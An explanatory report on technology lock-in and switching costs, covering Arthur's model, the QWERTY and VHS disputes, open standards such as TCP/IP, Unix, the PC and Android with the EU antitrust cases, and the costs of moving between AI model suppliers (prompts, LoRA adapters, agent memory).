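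If the other half of the users have the opposite tastes, with 8 for A and 10 for B, everybody chooses by taste while neither technology leads by more than 20. Each new user then moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. Eventually a run of similar users pushes the lead to 21, which takes 21 × 21 = 441 arrivals on average. From then on both types choose the leader, so each new user adds to the lead and the other technology never wins another customer.

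Which technology wins depends on the order in which adopters arrive, which Arthur includes among the "historical small events" that lie outside an observer's knowledge. An observer who knew all the tastes and the value of r could predict that one technology would take the market, but would give each a 50% chance. If A's fans valued it at 11 instead of 10, they would keep choosing A until B led by 31, and A's chance would rise to only about 60%.

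When r is zero, other people's choices don't matter, and everybody always follows private taste. The lead still wanders, but it doesn't affect later choices. A lead of 21 after 441 arrivals means a split of 231 to 210, or 52% to 48%, and as more users arrive the shares settle towards 50% each. If r is negative, popularity makes a technology less attractive, and users turn to whichever is behind. Hydroelectric power works like this because the best dam sites are used first.

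A government that wants to change the outcome therefore needs a much larger subsidy if it waits. When B leads by 21, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 will win back A's fans. After another 100 adopters the lead is 121, and the subsidy has to exceed 10.1 for A's fans and 14.1 for everybody else. Arthur warns that subsidies meant to keep both technologies in use are also risky, because small ones achieve nothing and large ones can drive out the leader.

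The model leaves out several things that could prevent this result. For example, users can't wait, and they don't consider what later users will do. The benefits of a technology also keep growing with each new adopter. Arthur points out that if they level off, the two technologies may share the market.

### Why firms charge little at first and more later

Network effects tie users to other people's choices, while switching costs tie customers to their own earlier choices. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys the theory of both. Much of the work on switching costs is Klemperer's, and its central idea is that firms compete hard for customers they can later charge more.

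Suppose a shop needs accounting software for two years, which costs any supplier $50 a year to provide. Moving the accounts to another supplier after the first year would cost the shop $20. In the second year a rival would offer the software at cost, for $50, so the current supplier can charge just under $70 without losing the shop. Suppliers know this in advance, and each would give up as much as $20 in the first year to get that position. Competition therefore drives the first price down to $30:

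| | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Switching cost of $20 | $30 | $70 | $100 |

The shop is locked in during the second year but pays no more overall. This is true even if the owner never thought about the second year, because the suppliers took it into account when they set their introductory prices. A low introductory price followed by a higher one therefore does not prove that customers lose.

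But Farrell and Klemperer think this result is fragile. If switching cost the shop $60, the second price would be $110, and the first would have to be minus $10 to keep the total at $100. A supplier that pays people to sign up will attract some who take the money and leave. If suppliers stop at a price of zero, the shop pays $110 in total. Suppliers may also spend their expected profits on advertising rather than discounts. Even if the total is right, customers buy too much while the price is low and too little when it is high.

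When firms have to charge old and new customers the same price, a firm with many locked-in customers would rather keep its price high and profit from them, while a small firm cuts its price to attract newcomers. The large firm's share then tends to shrink, so a market can be full of locked-in customers and still have no permanent leader. Switching costs make it easy to enter a market on a small scale by serving new customers, but hard to enter on a large scale, which requires winning over a rival's customers. They also give firms less reason to compete for each other's customers, and Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs are more likely to raise average prices than to lower them.

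Switching costs are hard to measure because customers differ and the costs rarely appear on a bill. One study in the survey put the cost of leaving a Norwegian bank at 4.12% of the customer's loan. Another found that households behaved as if changing their breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any box, which suggests that the method also picks up habit and taste. Farrell and Klemperer add that these studies assume that consumers never look ahead, although the theory is mostly about what happens over time.

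### The objection that somebody would fix the mistake

In the example with two types of user, neither technology is better for everybody. Arthur also gave a version in which users clearly end up with the wrong technology. All users have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each further adopter, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody tries B. If 100 people adopt A, they get 1,495 in total, but they would have got 1,885 from B.

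Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that the outcome in this example depends on what users know. If all users enjoy the benefits of the final network and can see how both technologies will improve, they will all choose B from the start. If each user benefits only from earlier adopters, and they know it, everyone will wait for someone else to go first. Users get locked into the worse technology only if they see nothing beyond their own immediate payoff. For that mistake to be avoidable, someone else must know that B is better and yet fail to make money from knowing it.

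Ownership is their main remedy. Suppose that a firm owns B and that A stays free. The firm has to pay the first user 6 to choose B over A, the second 5.7, and so on until B catches up after 20 users, for a total of 63. After that, B is worth more than an unused A, and the firm could charge the remaining users up to 948 in total. A firm that could foresee those figures would make the investment. If A also had an owner, that owner could offer subsidies too, but it would have less to spend because A creates less value.

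Liebowitz and Margolis also separate three claims that people make when they say that history has determined an outcome, which economists call path dependence:

| Degree | What happened | Was it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists, and it does no harm | No |
| Second | The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known | Only in hindsight |
| Third | People knew, or could have known, of a better option that was feasible, and the market didn't take it | Yes, and an avoidable one |

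They accept that harmless persistence and honest mistakes are common. They argue that only avoidable mistakes show that a market has failed, and they doubt that anyone has found a convincing example. Their test counts switching costs as real costs, so users who stay because switching would cost more than it saves are making the right decision.

### The keyboard and the video recorder

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes developed the layout in 1873 to stop his typewriter from jamming. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it became the standard largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. The layout remained the standard even after the jamming problem disappeared and August Dvorak introduced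 a rival in the 1930s. David repeated a claim that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this claim in 1990. They cited ergonomic studies that gave Dvorak's layout an advantage of 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian who has studied path dependence in railways and is closer to David's side, accepts that the experiments behind the ten-day figure were dubious. He also accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that switching would cost more than it was worth.

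But he finds that they never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They suggested that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but offered no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming the standard. The keyboard is therefore weak evidence of a costly market failure, though it is better evidence that an early accident can settle a standard for more than a century.

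The video recorder is a weaker example of lock-in. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but it still lost to VHS. That head start counts against the popular account, in which Betamax was the better machine and lost because VHS got ahead by luck. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that VHS won on its merits, because its larger cassette held more tape and so could always offer a longer recording, or a better picture for the same length. RCA began selling VHS machines in the United States in the summer of 1977 with the slogan "Four hours. $1000", and they outsold Betamax within months.

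Network effects still played a part, but later. Puffert cites Cusumano and colleagues (1992), who found that video shops stocked more films for the more popular system and that this finally drove Betamax out. The rental market emerged too late to explain VHS's early lead, but manufacturers and distributors had already begun to back VHS because they saw others doing so. Sony's early cassettes were also too short for an American football game, a problem Sony later solved. Puffert thinks this temporary flaw may have had permanent effects, while Liebowitz replied in 2002 that VHS's larger cassette was a lasting advantage.

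### The replies to Liebowitz and Margolis

David and Puffert reply that the objection is to a claim they rarely made. In their view, path dependence is interesting because the outcome can't be predicted from costs and tastes, whether or not anyone could have prevented it. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers that the model applies when people have limited information. This is normal with a new technology, since the investor who would have to subsidise B can't know how good it will be after 100 users.

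When a technology has an owner, users may gain little even if the better product wins. In the example above, B's owner keeps the market from being stuck with the inferior technology, but can then charge users almost all of the extra value B gives them over A. Puffert notes that the three degrees don't cover who gains and who loses. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that the better product will reliably win such a contest. If buyers expect the firm with the largest past share to keep leading, a rival has to offer them a much better deal, and the leader has little reason to improve its own.

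Britain's coal wagons may be the best example of costly lock-in. Railways there used small, old-fashioned wagons until the mid-twentieth century. According to Scott's research, as described by Puffert, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulation protected those owners, and a railway saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. Modern wagons replaced them only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. This may still not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the ownership rules earlier.

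Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that lock-in is rare because small groups of users can bargain with each other, firms can coordinate large groups, and firms have good reasons to make their products work together when that is efficient. He points out that almost any telephone user can call any other, whichever network they belong to. Katz and Shapiro's results suggest a limit to this argument, since the firm with the largest network is the most likely to refuse to make its products compatible.

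The two sides are partly answering different questions. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether a government could have done better, and their test is sensible for that purpose. But a customer whose only practical supplier raises prices has a problem whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

### What to check before calling a market locked in

An observer should first find out what keeps users from leaving and whether it still does so at the market's current size. A messaging app may gain a lot of value from its hundredth user but almost none from its hundred-millionth. If the benefits of adding users have levelled off, a smaller rival can survive.

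Lock-in also depends on whether the benefits of a large network belong to one supplier. Telephone users gain from a huge network, but they don't all need the same company because the companies' networks connect. Compatible products, adapters and published standards weaken a leader's hold, so an observer should ask whether they exist and whether the leader can withdraw or block them.

There must also be good evidence that a better alternative exists. The keyboard dispute rested on a few experiments that looked much weaker once somebody checked them. A fair comparison covers what users care about, which for video recorders included tape length as well as picture quality.

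New customers have nothing to switch from, so their choices help distinguish switching costs from network effects. If they choose the rival while existing customers stay with the leader, switching costs are probably holding the existing customers, and the leader's share will shrink as newcomers arrive. If newcomers also choose the leader, even though they would prefer the rival's product if both were equally popular, a network effect is at work and the whole market may be locked in.

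A large buyer, a standards body or the owner of a rival product who can afford early discounts may also have the means and the motive to organise a move. An early lead can disappear quickly, as Betamax's did when a determined competitor arrived with a better offer. The strongest evidence of lock-in is therefore a leader that has raised its prices or fallen behind for years without losing its users.

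Lock-in can differ between users. If moving costs $20 and the rival product is worth $5 more a year, a customer who needs the product for three more years is locked in, but one who needs it for five should switch.

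## What did open standards do to earlier technology markets?

Open standards have let new suppliers into markets that a single firm might otherwise have controlled. They have been less effective at preventing dominance, because control often moved to another part of the product that stayed closed. This happened with the personal computer and with Android phones.

### The owner's trade-off

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a dominant firm loses money by making its product compatible with a rival's. Why would the owner of a valuable technology ever open it? Shapiro and Varian, in *The Art of Standards Wars*, describe battles for dominance between incompatible technologies as a fixture of the information age. A firm in such a battle needs users quickly, and openness can attract them. In their book *Information Rules* (1999), the same economists express the owner's choice as a product of two numbers:

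owner's reward = total value added to the industry × owner's share of that value

Opening a technology tends to raise the total value it creates and lower the share its owner keeps. Suppose a closed technology would create $100 million of value and its owner would keep 60%, or $60 million. If opening it would raise the total to $500 million, the owner gains only by keeping more than 12%. At 10%, the owner would get $50 million, which is $10 million less than by staying closed, even though everyone else would gain $410 million.

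*How open is open enough* (West, 2003) describes this trade-off as one between adoption and appropriability, the ability to keep some of the returns. West studied Apple, IBM and Sun Microsystems, three computer makers that tried to get both. One method was to open some layers of a product completely and keep the rest closed, as Apple did when it opened the lowest layers of its Mac operating system. The other was to disclose a technology on terms that made it hard for competitors to exploit. Sun's 1999 licence for the programming platform Java let people modify the source code and distribute it free in open-source projects, but Sun charged royalties on commercial redistribution and required compatibility tests. The licence for Mistral Large 4 makes a similar trade-off.

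### Specifications that no single firm owned

The internet's core protocols, TCP/IP, are much more open than that. IP gives each machine an address and sets the format of the packets that carry data. TCP numbers the data so that the receiving computer can put it in order and request anything missing. Routers need only the address to pass a packet on, so an office network, a telephone line and a satellite link can carry parts of the same message even though they work differently.

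Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design for TCP/IP in 1974, and the American research network ARPANET switched to it on 1 January 1983. Anyone could read the specifications and build equipment that followed them without paying for a licence. IBM and the minicomputer maker DEC designed their network systems around their own machines. TCP/IP let a customer connect computers from both and later replace either supplier without rebuilding the network.

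A free implementation also helped TCP/IP spread. Bill Joy, later a founder of Sun, wrote it for the University of California's version of the Unix operating system, and its licence let companies reuse the code. Microsoft used networking technology from that system in Windows. West reports that open-source developers accused Microsoft of then extending it in ways that made Windows incompatible with Unix-like systems. A firm with enough users can weaken a standard in this way without owning it. But by 2003 even the most proprietary computer platforms included TCP/IP.

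The internet's open protocols did not prevent concentration among the services that run over them. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) put Google's share of internet search above 90% in most countries of the European Economic Area. The protocols made it easier for Google to enter the market, because it could start a search engine without any network owner's permission, but they did not limit its growth.

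Unix became a shared standard indirectly. A 1956 antitrust settlement barred its owner, AT&T, from selling computer products, so for years AT&T only licensed the source code. By the 1980s Unix was the preferred system for workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used. Industry committees gradually took over its APIs and published them as standards, which several developers implemented independently. These APIs determine whether a program written for one machine will run on another.

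Four firms (Sun, IBM, HP and DEC) held most of the workstation market, and none had more than 35%, so buyers had a real choice. But four firms with 22% each would alone bring the HHI to 1,936, above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Switching took more work than buyers might expect from a shared standard, because the makers used different processors and added their own functions to Unix. These differences raised costs for users and software developers until the firms agreed on common specifications in the mid-1990s.

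### How IBM lost the personal computer

IBM had dominated mainframes since the 1960s by making the processors, the operating system and most of the equipment itself. In 1980 it was worried about losing the new market for personal computers, so it rushed to build a PC. To save time, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both suppliers remained free to sell to other companies.

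The IBM PC went on sale in 1981 and soon became the standard nearly everywhere except Japan, where NEC's own design led until 1995. But competitors could buy the same main parts. West also blames unexpected legal defeats over the copyright in the machine's ROM, its built-in code. Other firms were soon selling "clones" that ran the same programs. By 1990 the layers of three typical computers had these owners:

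| Layer | IBM S/390 mainframe | Sun SparcStation workstation | Compaq DeskPro PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | IBM | Sun | Intel |
| Operating system | IBM | Licensed Unix with Sun's additions | Microsoft |
| Applications | IBM and others | Sun and others | Others |

A customer could replace an IBM PC with a Compaq and keep every program, so switching between makers was very easy. Over the next decade, IBM spent billions of dollars on proprietary technologies to win back its lead, but failed. People in the industry stopped calling the platform the "IBM PC" and began calling it "Wintel", after Windows and Intel.

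Competition between PC makers helped move profits to the owner of the operating system. Suppose a customer will pay $1,500 for a working computer that costs $1,200 to build, excluding the operating system. If the computer maker has enough market power to keep a $200 margin, at most $100 is left for the operating system. If competition removes that margin, the owner of the only suitable operating system can charge up to $300. Cheaper computers also bring in more users, which strengthens the network effect that protects Windows.

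The PC was never an open standard in the strict sense, because IBM did not hand its design to a committee and Microsoft and Intel owned its two most important components. AT&T licensed Unix to many hardware makers, as Microsoft did with its own operating systems, and this kept any one hardware maker from dominating. But in the 1990s Microsoft still controlled the Windows APIs and produced the only implementation, while committees controlled the Unix APIs. West concludes that this let Microsoft earn monopoly profits. The comparison isn't perfect, because Unix workstations were a smaller market with more technical customers.

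Users still gained a lot from the change. Andrew Grove, who ran Intel, argued that an industry of specialist firms is more efficient than one where each firm makes everything, because each specialist can serve the whole market and spread its costs over more sales. Intel profited enormously from this arrangement, but Grove's argument about costs is sound. It doesn't show how much of the saving a firm that dominates one layer passes on to customers.

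### How Google kept control of Android

Android is an open-source operating system. Google bought its original developer in 2005, when it expected people to move from desktop computers to phones and wanted them to keep using its search engine. Google publishes Android's source code, which anyone may modify to create a separate version, or fork. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) explains that this code covers only an operating system's basic features. Google's own apps are closed source, and phone makers need a contract to install them.

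By 2018 about 80% of the world's smartphones ran Android. Among operating systems that phone makers can license, Google's share outside China was above 95%, which alone puts the HHI above 9,000. That market excludes Apple, which doesn't license its system. The European Commission found that competition from Apple did too little to restrain Google, partly because Android users who switched would lose apps and data. Those who did switch would probably keep using Google Search, since it was the default on Apple's phones.

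The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over three kinds of contract:

| Contract | What the phone maker received | What it had to accept | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | The Play Store, Google's app store | Google Search and the Chrome browser installed in advance | Illegal |
| Anti-fragmentation | Licences for the Play Store and Google Search | No sales of phones with unapproved forks | Illegal |
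| Revenue sharing across a range of devices | A share of Google's advertising revenue | No rival search service installed in advance on any device in the range | Finding annulled |

The Play Store made the first two hard to refuse. It supplied more than 90% of the apps downloaded on Android devices, and users could not lawfully download the store themselves. A company with thirty models that sold even one with Fire OS, Amazon's fork of Android, would have lost the Play Store on the other twenty-nine. The Commission found evidence that Google's conduct had stopped several large manufacturers from selling Fire OS devices. Developers of forks also could not use Google's proprietary APIs, which made it harder to offer an equivalent product.

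Default settings protected the search engine too. In 2016, users made more than 95% of searches on Android devices through Google, which came preinstalled. On Windows Mobile devices, which came with Microsoft's Bing instead, Google's share was below 25%. These figures probably overstate the effect of preinstallation, because users chose their own phones, and people who bought a Microsoft phone may have liked Microsoft's other products more than most people do.

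The Commission objected to the revenue-sharing contracts because they made even a small deal expensive for a rival. For example, if Google paid a manufacturer €1 for each of ten million phones, a rival that wanted its search app on one million of them would have to replace the whole €10 million, or €10 for each phone it gained. The General Court, the EU's lower court, accepted that the contracts required exclusivity but found errors in the Commission's proof that they could shut out an equally efficient competitor. It annulled that finding and cut the fine to €4.125 billion.

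Google argued that the rest of its terms funded a free operating system, prevented a confusing mixture of incompatible versions, and still allowed manufacturers to install rival apps alongside its own. According to AP (2026), Google also argued that free, open-source Android had produced low-cost phones and more competition with Apple. That last claim is plausible, and the Commission said it was not challenging the open-source model. The Commission accepted that Google could set technical requirements for devices that carried its apps, but saw no need for a ban that covered a manufacturer's other devices. It also noted that Google already earned billions of dollars a year from the Play Store alone.

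The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court largely confirms the Commission's decision* (2022) reports that the General Court did not consider Android's open-source licence a sufficient constraint on Google's dominance. The General Court also noted that some form of revenue-sharing contract ruled out the freedom to install rival apps on more than half of the Android devices with Google's apps sold in the area between 2011 and 2016.

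Google lost its final appeal on 2 July 2026. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without the contracts. The ruling establishes that Google broke the law, but not how much smaller its share of search would have been without them.

China gives a rough idea of what Android's open code can do without Google's apps. Google's Play Store isn't available there, and manufacturers such as Xiaomi and Oppo sell Android phones with their own app stores. They could do this because the code was free to use and nobody there needed Google's apps to sell a phone. However, China also blocks many of Google's services, so its experience shows what happens when Google, the owner of the closed layer, is absent rather than facing competition.

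### When a regulator orders an interface opened

The Commission had already tried to force Microsoft to open an interface. In 2004 it ruled that Microsoft had illegally withheld information from makers of rival work group servers, which manage an office's files, printers and user accounts. These servers have to exchange messages with Windows PCs, so an office full of those PCs had good reason to avoid a server that could not do this properly, even if it was cheaper or more reliable than Microsoft's.

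The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to supply complete and accurate specifications of the protocols involved. Microsoft could keep the Windows source code secret, because competitors needed to know only what messages to send and how to interpret the replies. The EU's lower court upheld the order in September 2007.

Much of the dispute after 2004 was about price. Microsoft first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the secret information and another 3.87% for a patent licence. A licensee with annual sales of €10 million would have paid €298,000 a year for the information alone. In October 2007 Microsoft replaced the charge for the information with a single payment of €10,000. The change mattered especially to Samba, a free program that lets other systems share files and printers with Windows PCs, because a project that gives its software away has no product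 revenue to pay a percentage from. Samba's developers obtained the documents that December, more than three and a half years after the order.

The Commission later fined Microsoft another €899 million for charging unreasonable prices, and the court reduced the fine to €860 million in 2012. A mandatory interface can therefore help competitors without giving them the product behind it, but only if the regulator also polices the price and quality of the documents. The effect on competition is harder to judge because servers running the open-source system Linux were spreading at the same time for other reasons.

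### Access and control in handheld computers

In each of these cases, outsiders gained access to a technology, but only in some did the owner lose control of it. In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010), Kevin Boudreau tried to separate the effects of these two changes. He compared how quickly new devices appeared under different policies on access and control, using data on 21 handheld computing systems (pocket organisers and the first smartphones) from 1990 to 2004.

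The owner of an operating system could grant access by letting independent hardware companies build devices for it, while still deciding how the system developed. Palm did this when it licensed its software to Sony and Handspring. An owner could go further and give up some control over the system itself. Symbian, for example, belonged jointly to several competing phone makers, so none of them could direct it alone.

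When platform owners gave hardware companies more access, the companies developed new devices up to five times as fast, depending on how much access the owners gave and how they gave it. Giving up control of the platform as well had a further positive effect, about a tenth as large.

Platform owners chose their own policies, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A company might have licensed its system because it expected demand to take off, and that demand might explain some of the new devices. Boudreau also measured the number of new devices rather than prices or market shares. A platform can have dozens of device makers that all depend on one owner, as Android did. So even if giving up control has only a small effect on innovation, it could have a larger effect on dependence.

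### Why firms open up when they are behind

West concludes that computer companies prefer closed platforms when they can sustain them, because they are harder to imitate and bring better margins. Usually only one or two market leaders can do so. A firm with a small share sells too little to cover the cost of developing everything itself, and its customers can insist on a shared standard. It also has less to lose by opening its platform, since even a large share of an unused technology has no value.

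How open Sun made its products depended on their market position. Its office software, StarOffice, lagged badly behind Microsoft Office, and in 2000 Sun released all of the code for anyone to use, even in commercial products. Sun was much more protective of Solaris, the operating system that set its workstations apart, and of Java. It spent three years trying to have Java adopted as a formal standard while keeping control of it, then withdrew, partly because it would have had to surrender intellectual property to the standards body. Joy explained why Sun would not use a fully open licence for all its software by saying, "I'll lose control of it." Microsoft, which was well ahead with Windows, let PC makers and large customers read the source code but not change it.

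A firm may open a layer because it is behind, but it can also gain by opening one that earns it little, if doing so increases demand for something else it sells. IBM supported Linux because it made much of its money from large computers and services, and a free operating system made these more attractive. Apple and Sun had more to fear from Linux, since better software was their main advantage over other computer makers. Google had a reason similar to IBM's for giving Android away, because every additional smartphone could bring more searches and advertising revenue.

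Once a technology has beaten its competitors, its owner may need less help with adoption and want a larger share of the value. Suppose the owner from the first example opened its technology and now keeps 15% of $500 million, or $75 million. If closing the next version cut the total to $400 million but raised the owner's share to 40%, the owner would make $160 million. Some AI developers have also moved towards more closed releases.

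The owner of open-source code usually cannot take back what it has released, as with downloaded weights, but it can keep later improvements to itself, add closed features or publish new code less often. Users can continue the old version themselves, but only if enough people will maintain it and the contracts for other necessary parts allow them to use it.

Google has recently made Android's development less open. Winaero's *Google is starting publishing Android source code twice a year* reports that in 2025 the company began developing new releases entirely in private. A notice on the Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin* page says that from 2026 Google will publish source code only in the second and fourth quarters. Heise's *Android* (2026) explains that Google used to publish the code every quarter and that independent versions such as GrapheneOS and LineageOS rely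 on it.

According to LWN's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year*, a Google spokesperson said that the new timetable would simplify development and make the code more stable and secure, and that Google's commitment to the open project had not changed. Security patches keep their old schedule. The reasons may well be genuine, but developers of independent versions still have to wait longer for new features, because Google alone decides when to publish.

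West bases his account on three companies that had all once succeeded with closed products, and he warns against generalising too far from them. Opening a product also does not guarantee a company's recovery. Open-source projects often fail because too few people contribute, and StarOffice's free successor never displaced Microsoft Office.

### What would count against the pattern

These cases suggest that opening one layer of a technology lowers barriers to entry at that layer, and that control can move to another layer that users still need. The first claim has better support, because PC clones, Unix workstations and Android phones each came from several competing manufacturers that shared an operating system. The second is harder to test because almost every industry has a concentrated layer somewhere, and anyone who looks for one afterwards will usually find it.

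Google came to dominate search after the open internet protocols were established, but nobody has shown that the protocols caused its dominance, and a closed network might also have had a dominant search engine. The PC is better evidence of a causal link, because computer makers depended directly on Windows, and competition among them left more of the customer's money for Microsoft. Android is stronger evidence still, because Google's contracts with manufacturers show how it used its closed apps to restrict what they did with the open code.

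A market would be evidence against the first part if the standard's owner published a complete specification, capable firms were free to build to it, and one supplier still kept nearly all the sales for many years. An observer would first have to rule out restrictions on use, since a standard can be called open and still have them. The European mobile phone standard GSM was nominally open, but West notes that its leading backers, Nokia and Ericsson, built it on patents that they used to keep Japanese manufacturers out of Europe.

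If a product stayed competitive at every layer its users needed for decades after one layer opened, that would show that control does not have to move to another layer. Unix workstations came fairly close in the 1990s. Committees controlled the APIs, and four large makers each designed their own processors. But the example is inconclusive because cheaper machines with Intel processors, running Windows or Linux, were already taking their customers.

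## Do open weights make it cheaper to leave a model supplier?

Open weights make it much cheaper to change the company that runs a model, but they do little to cut the cost of replacing the model itself. A company that replaces Qwen with another model, even an open-weight one, has to check and adjust most of what it has built around Qwen. The effect differs between the main sources of switching cost:

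| Source of cost | Moving the same open-weight model to a new host | Moving to a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Almost removed | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuned versions | Removed if the customer holds the files | Slightly reduced |
| Stored agent memory | Removed if the customer stores it | Unchanged |
| Tool connections | Reduced | Unchanged |
| Staff experience | Almost removed | Unchanged |
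| Cloud contracts | Reduced | Reduced if the new model is also open-weight |
| Software tied to one maker's chips | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Customers who have downloaded a model's weights can also keep using it after the developer retires it. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires one of its main models, but may give only two weeks' notice for a preview model. It released the first version of GPT-5 in August 2025, announced its retirement in June 2026 and plans to shut it down on 11 December 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the recommended replacement in August 2026 but GPT-6.1 Sol by November, so customers who had already tested the first replacement had reason to test again.

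### Prompts and tests

Most applications send the model a long prompt that describes the task, the rules and the form of the answer. Engineers refine these prompts by trial and error, so they suit the model they were tested on. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched for the best prompt for each of several models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Llama 3.1 70B solved 79.5% of them with its own best prompt but only 68.7% with GPT-5's. GPT-5 lost little in the reverse swap, solving 99.4% with its own prompt and 97.0% with Llama's, a difference of four problems.

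These losses occur partly because developers train their models on different texts and mark the parts of a conversation differently. Llama 3, for example, has a role for tool calls that GPT models lack. Several of the researchers work at the consulting firm Accenture, and their paper offers a tool to close the gap, which gives them an interest in reporting a large one.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) covers every pairing of eleven models on a test of logical inference, and found that accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% when a model used a prompt tuned for another. This is compatible with the more worrying earlier result because the baselines differ. Wang and colleagues compared the borrowed prompt with the best one for the new model, whereas the 1.4% is relative to the new model's ordinary performance. A tuned prompt therefore tends to lose its advantage after a switch of models without doing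 much harm.

A prompt tuned on one model can sometimes improve another model's performance. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%, though the effect depended on the pair of models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) examined prompts that researchers had cut to the shortest examples that still worked on one model. Most also worked on the other five models tested, but one shortened for a Qwen model failed on all five. The longer prompts worked more reliably across models. A company that trims its prompts to save money on one model may therefore make them harder to reuse on another.

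The labour of switching models may cost more than the lost accuracy. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos et al., 2026) estimates that moving a set of prompts by hand takes about 60 person-days per model, compared with 2 using the researchers' own automated tool. The researchers work at Amazon, where the prompts extracted details such as a shirt's colour from product listings. The 60-day figure seems to be a rough estimate, since it is the same for all five models listed.

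Amazon's Nova Lite scored 75.1% on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness with the old prompt unchanged, and 76.6% with a version that experts had rewritten. With the larger Nova Premier, the old prompt did as well as the experts' version. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the automated tool raised the score by 0.6 points but tripled the cost of each request. Task descriptions carried over reliably, but rules about output format needed revision.

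Tests are easier to move than prompts. A list of requests with known correct answers works on any model, and it lets a company automate much of the remaining work of switching. But tests that a team wrote around one model's typical mistakes may miss the next model's. Teams may also have to move their tests when they don't want to change models. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for Evals, its own testing service, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them even if they were happy with the models.

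### Fine-tuned versions

Many companies fine-tune a model through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is a table of weights with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables to it:

W′ = W + B × A

If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in W. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a 35-megabyte adapter for a small Qwen model.

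An adapter file is easy to copy, but it is made for one particular set of weights. In one upgrade that *Heirloom* covers, the new base model has fewer layers, most of them of a different type, and a larger vocabulary with different numbering, so the old adapter no longer fits. Even when the shapes match, the adapter may perform poorly. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on later versions of the same model and found that performance depended on how the base had changed.

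A company that still has its training examples can make a new adapter when it changes models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a project that fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to choose headlines for about $3 in computing, though the engineering took considerable effort. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) points out that many companies no longer have the original examples, and proposes converting the old adapter mathematically, without data or retraining. *Don't Start Over* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues) addresses a similar problem with "soft prompts", strings of numbers that a system learns for each user and that become useless when the model changes. Conversions like Cross-LoRA's work directly on the weights, so customers can use them only if they have the weights of both models.

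For fine-tuned models, open weights help most when the customer wants to keep using the same model. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions customers have fine-tuned from it, and customers never receive the model files. It scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for removal on 23 October 2026. From 6 January 2027, customers will also be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-serve platform. OpenAI's customers can take their training examples elsewhere, but a customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep the fine-tuned model as well.

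### Agent memory and staff experience

An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps, often keeping notes about earlier work and the user's preferences. A different model can read these notes if they are in plain text, but it may respond to them differently. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compares agents that ran on GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek models. After the researchers put the agents under pressure, their compliance rates differed by only 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points, but the stored information affected Gemma most and GLM hardly at all.

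Switching models in the middle of a conversation can cause problems too. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues had one model handle the early turns and another the last, and found that even a single switch could change performance. A company can avoid some of this risk by letting conversations finish on the old model and starting new ones on the new model.

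How easily a customer can leave a model supplier usually depends more on who stores its conversation history than on who holds the weights. OpenAI's Assistants API kept conversations on OpenAI's servers, and customers had to move to newer interfaces before the API closed in August 2026. A company that keeps this history in its own database avoids that problem whether its model is open or closed.

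Staff experience is harder to copy. Employees learn which instructions a model tends not to follow, what errors it makes and how to catch them. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Some respondents said that their investment in prompts, safeguards and agents made it harder to change models, but their answers don't show how much changing would cost.

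### Interfaces that work with any model

Open interfaces can lower the cost of reconnecting tools whether or not the weights are open. A company with ten AI applications and twenty tools, such as a calendar and a customer database, could need 10 × 20 = 200 connections. If every application and tool supports the same interface, the company needs only 10 + 20 = 30 pieces of software to connect them.

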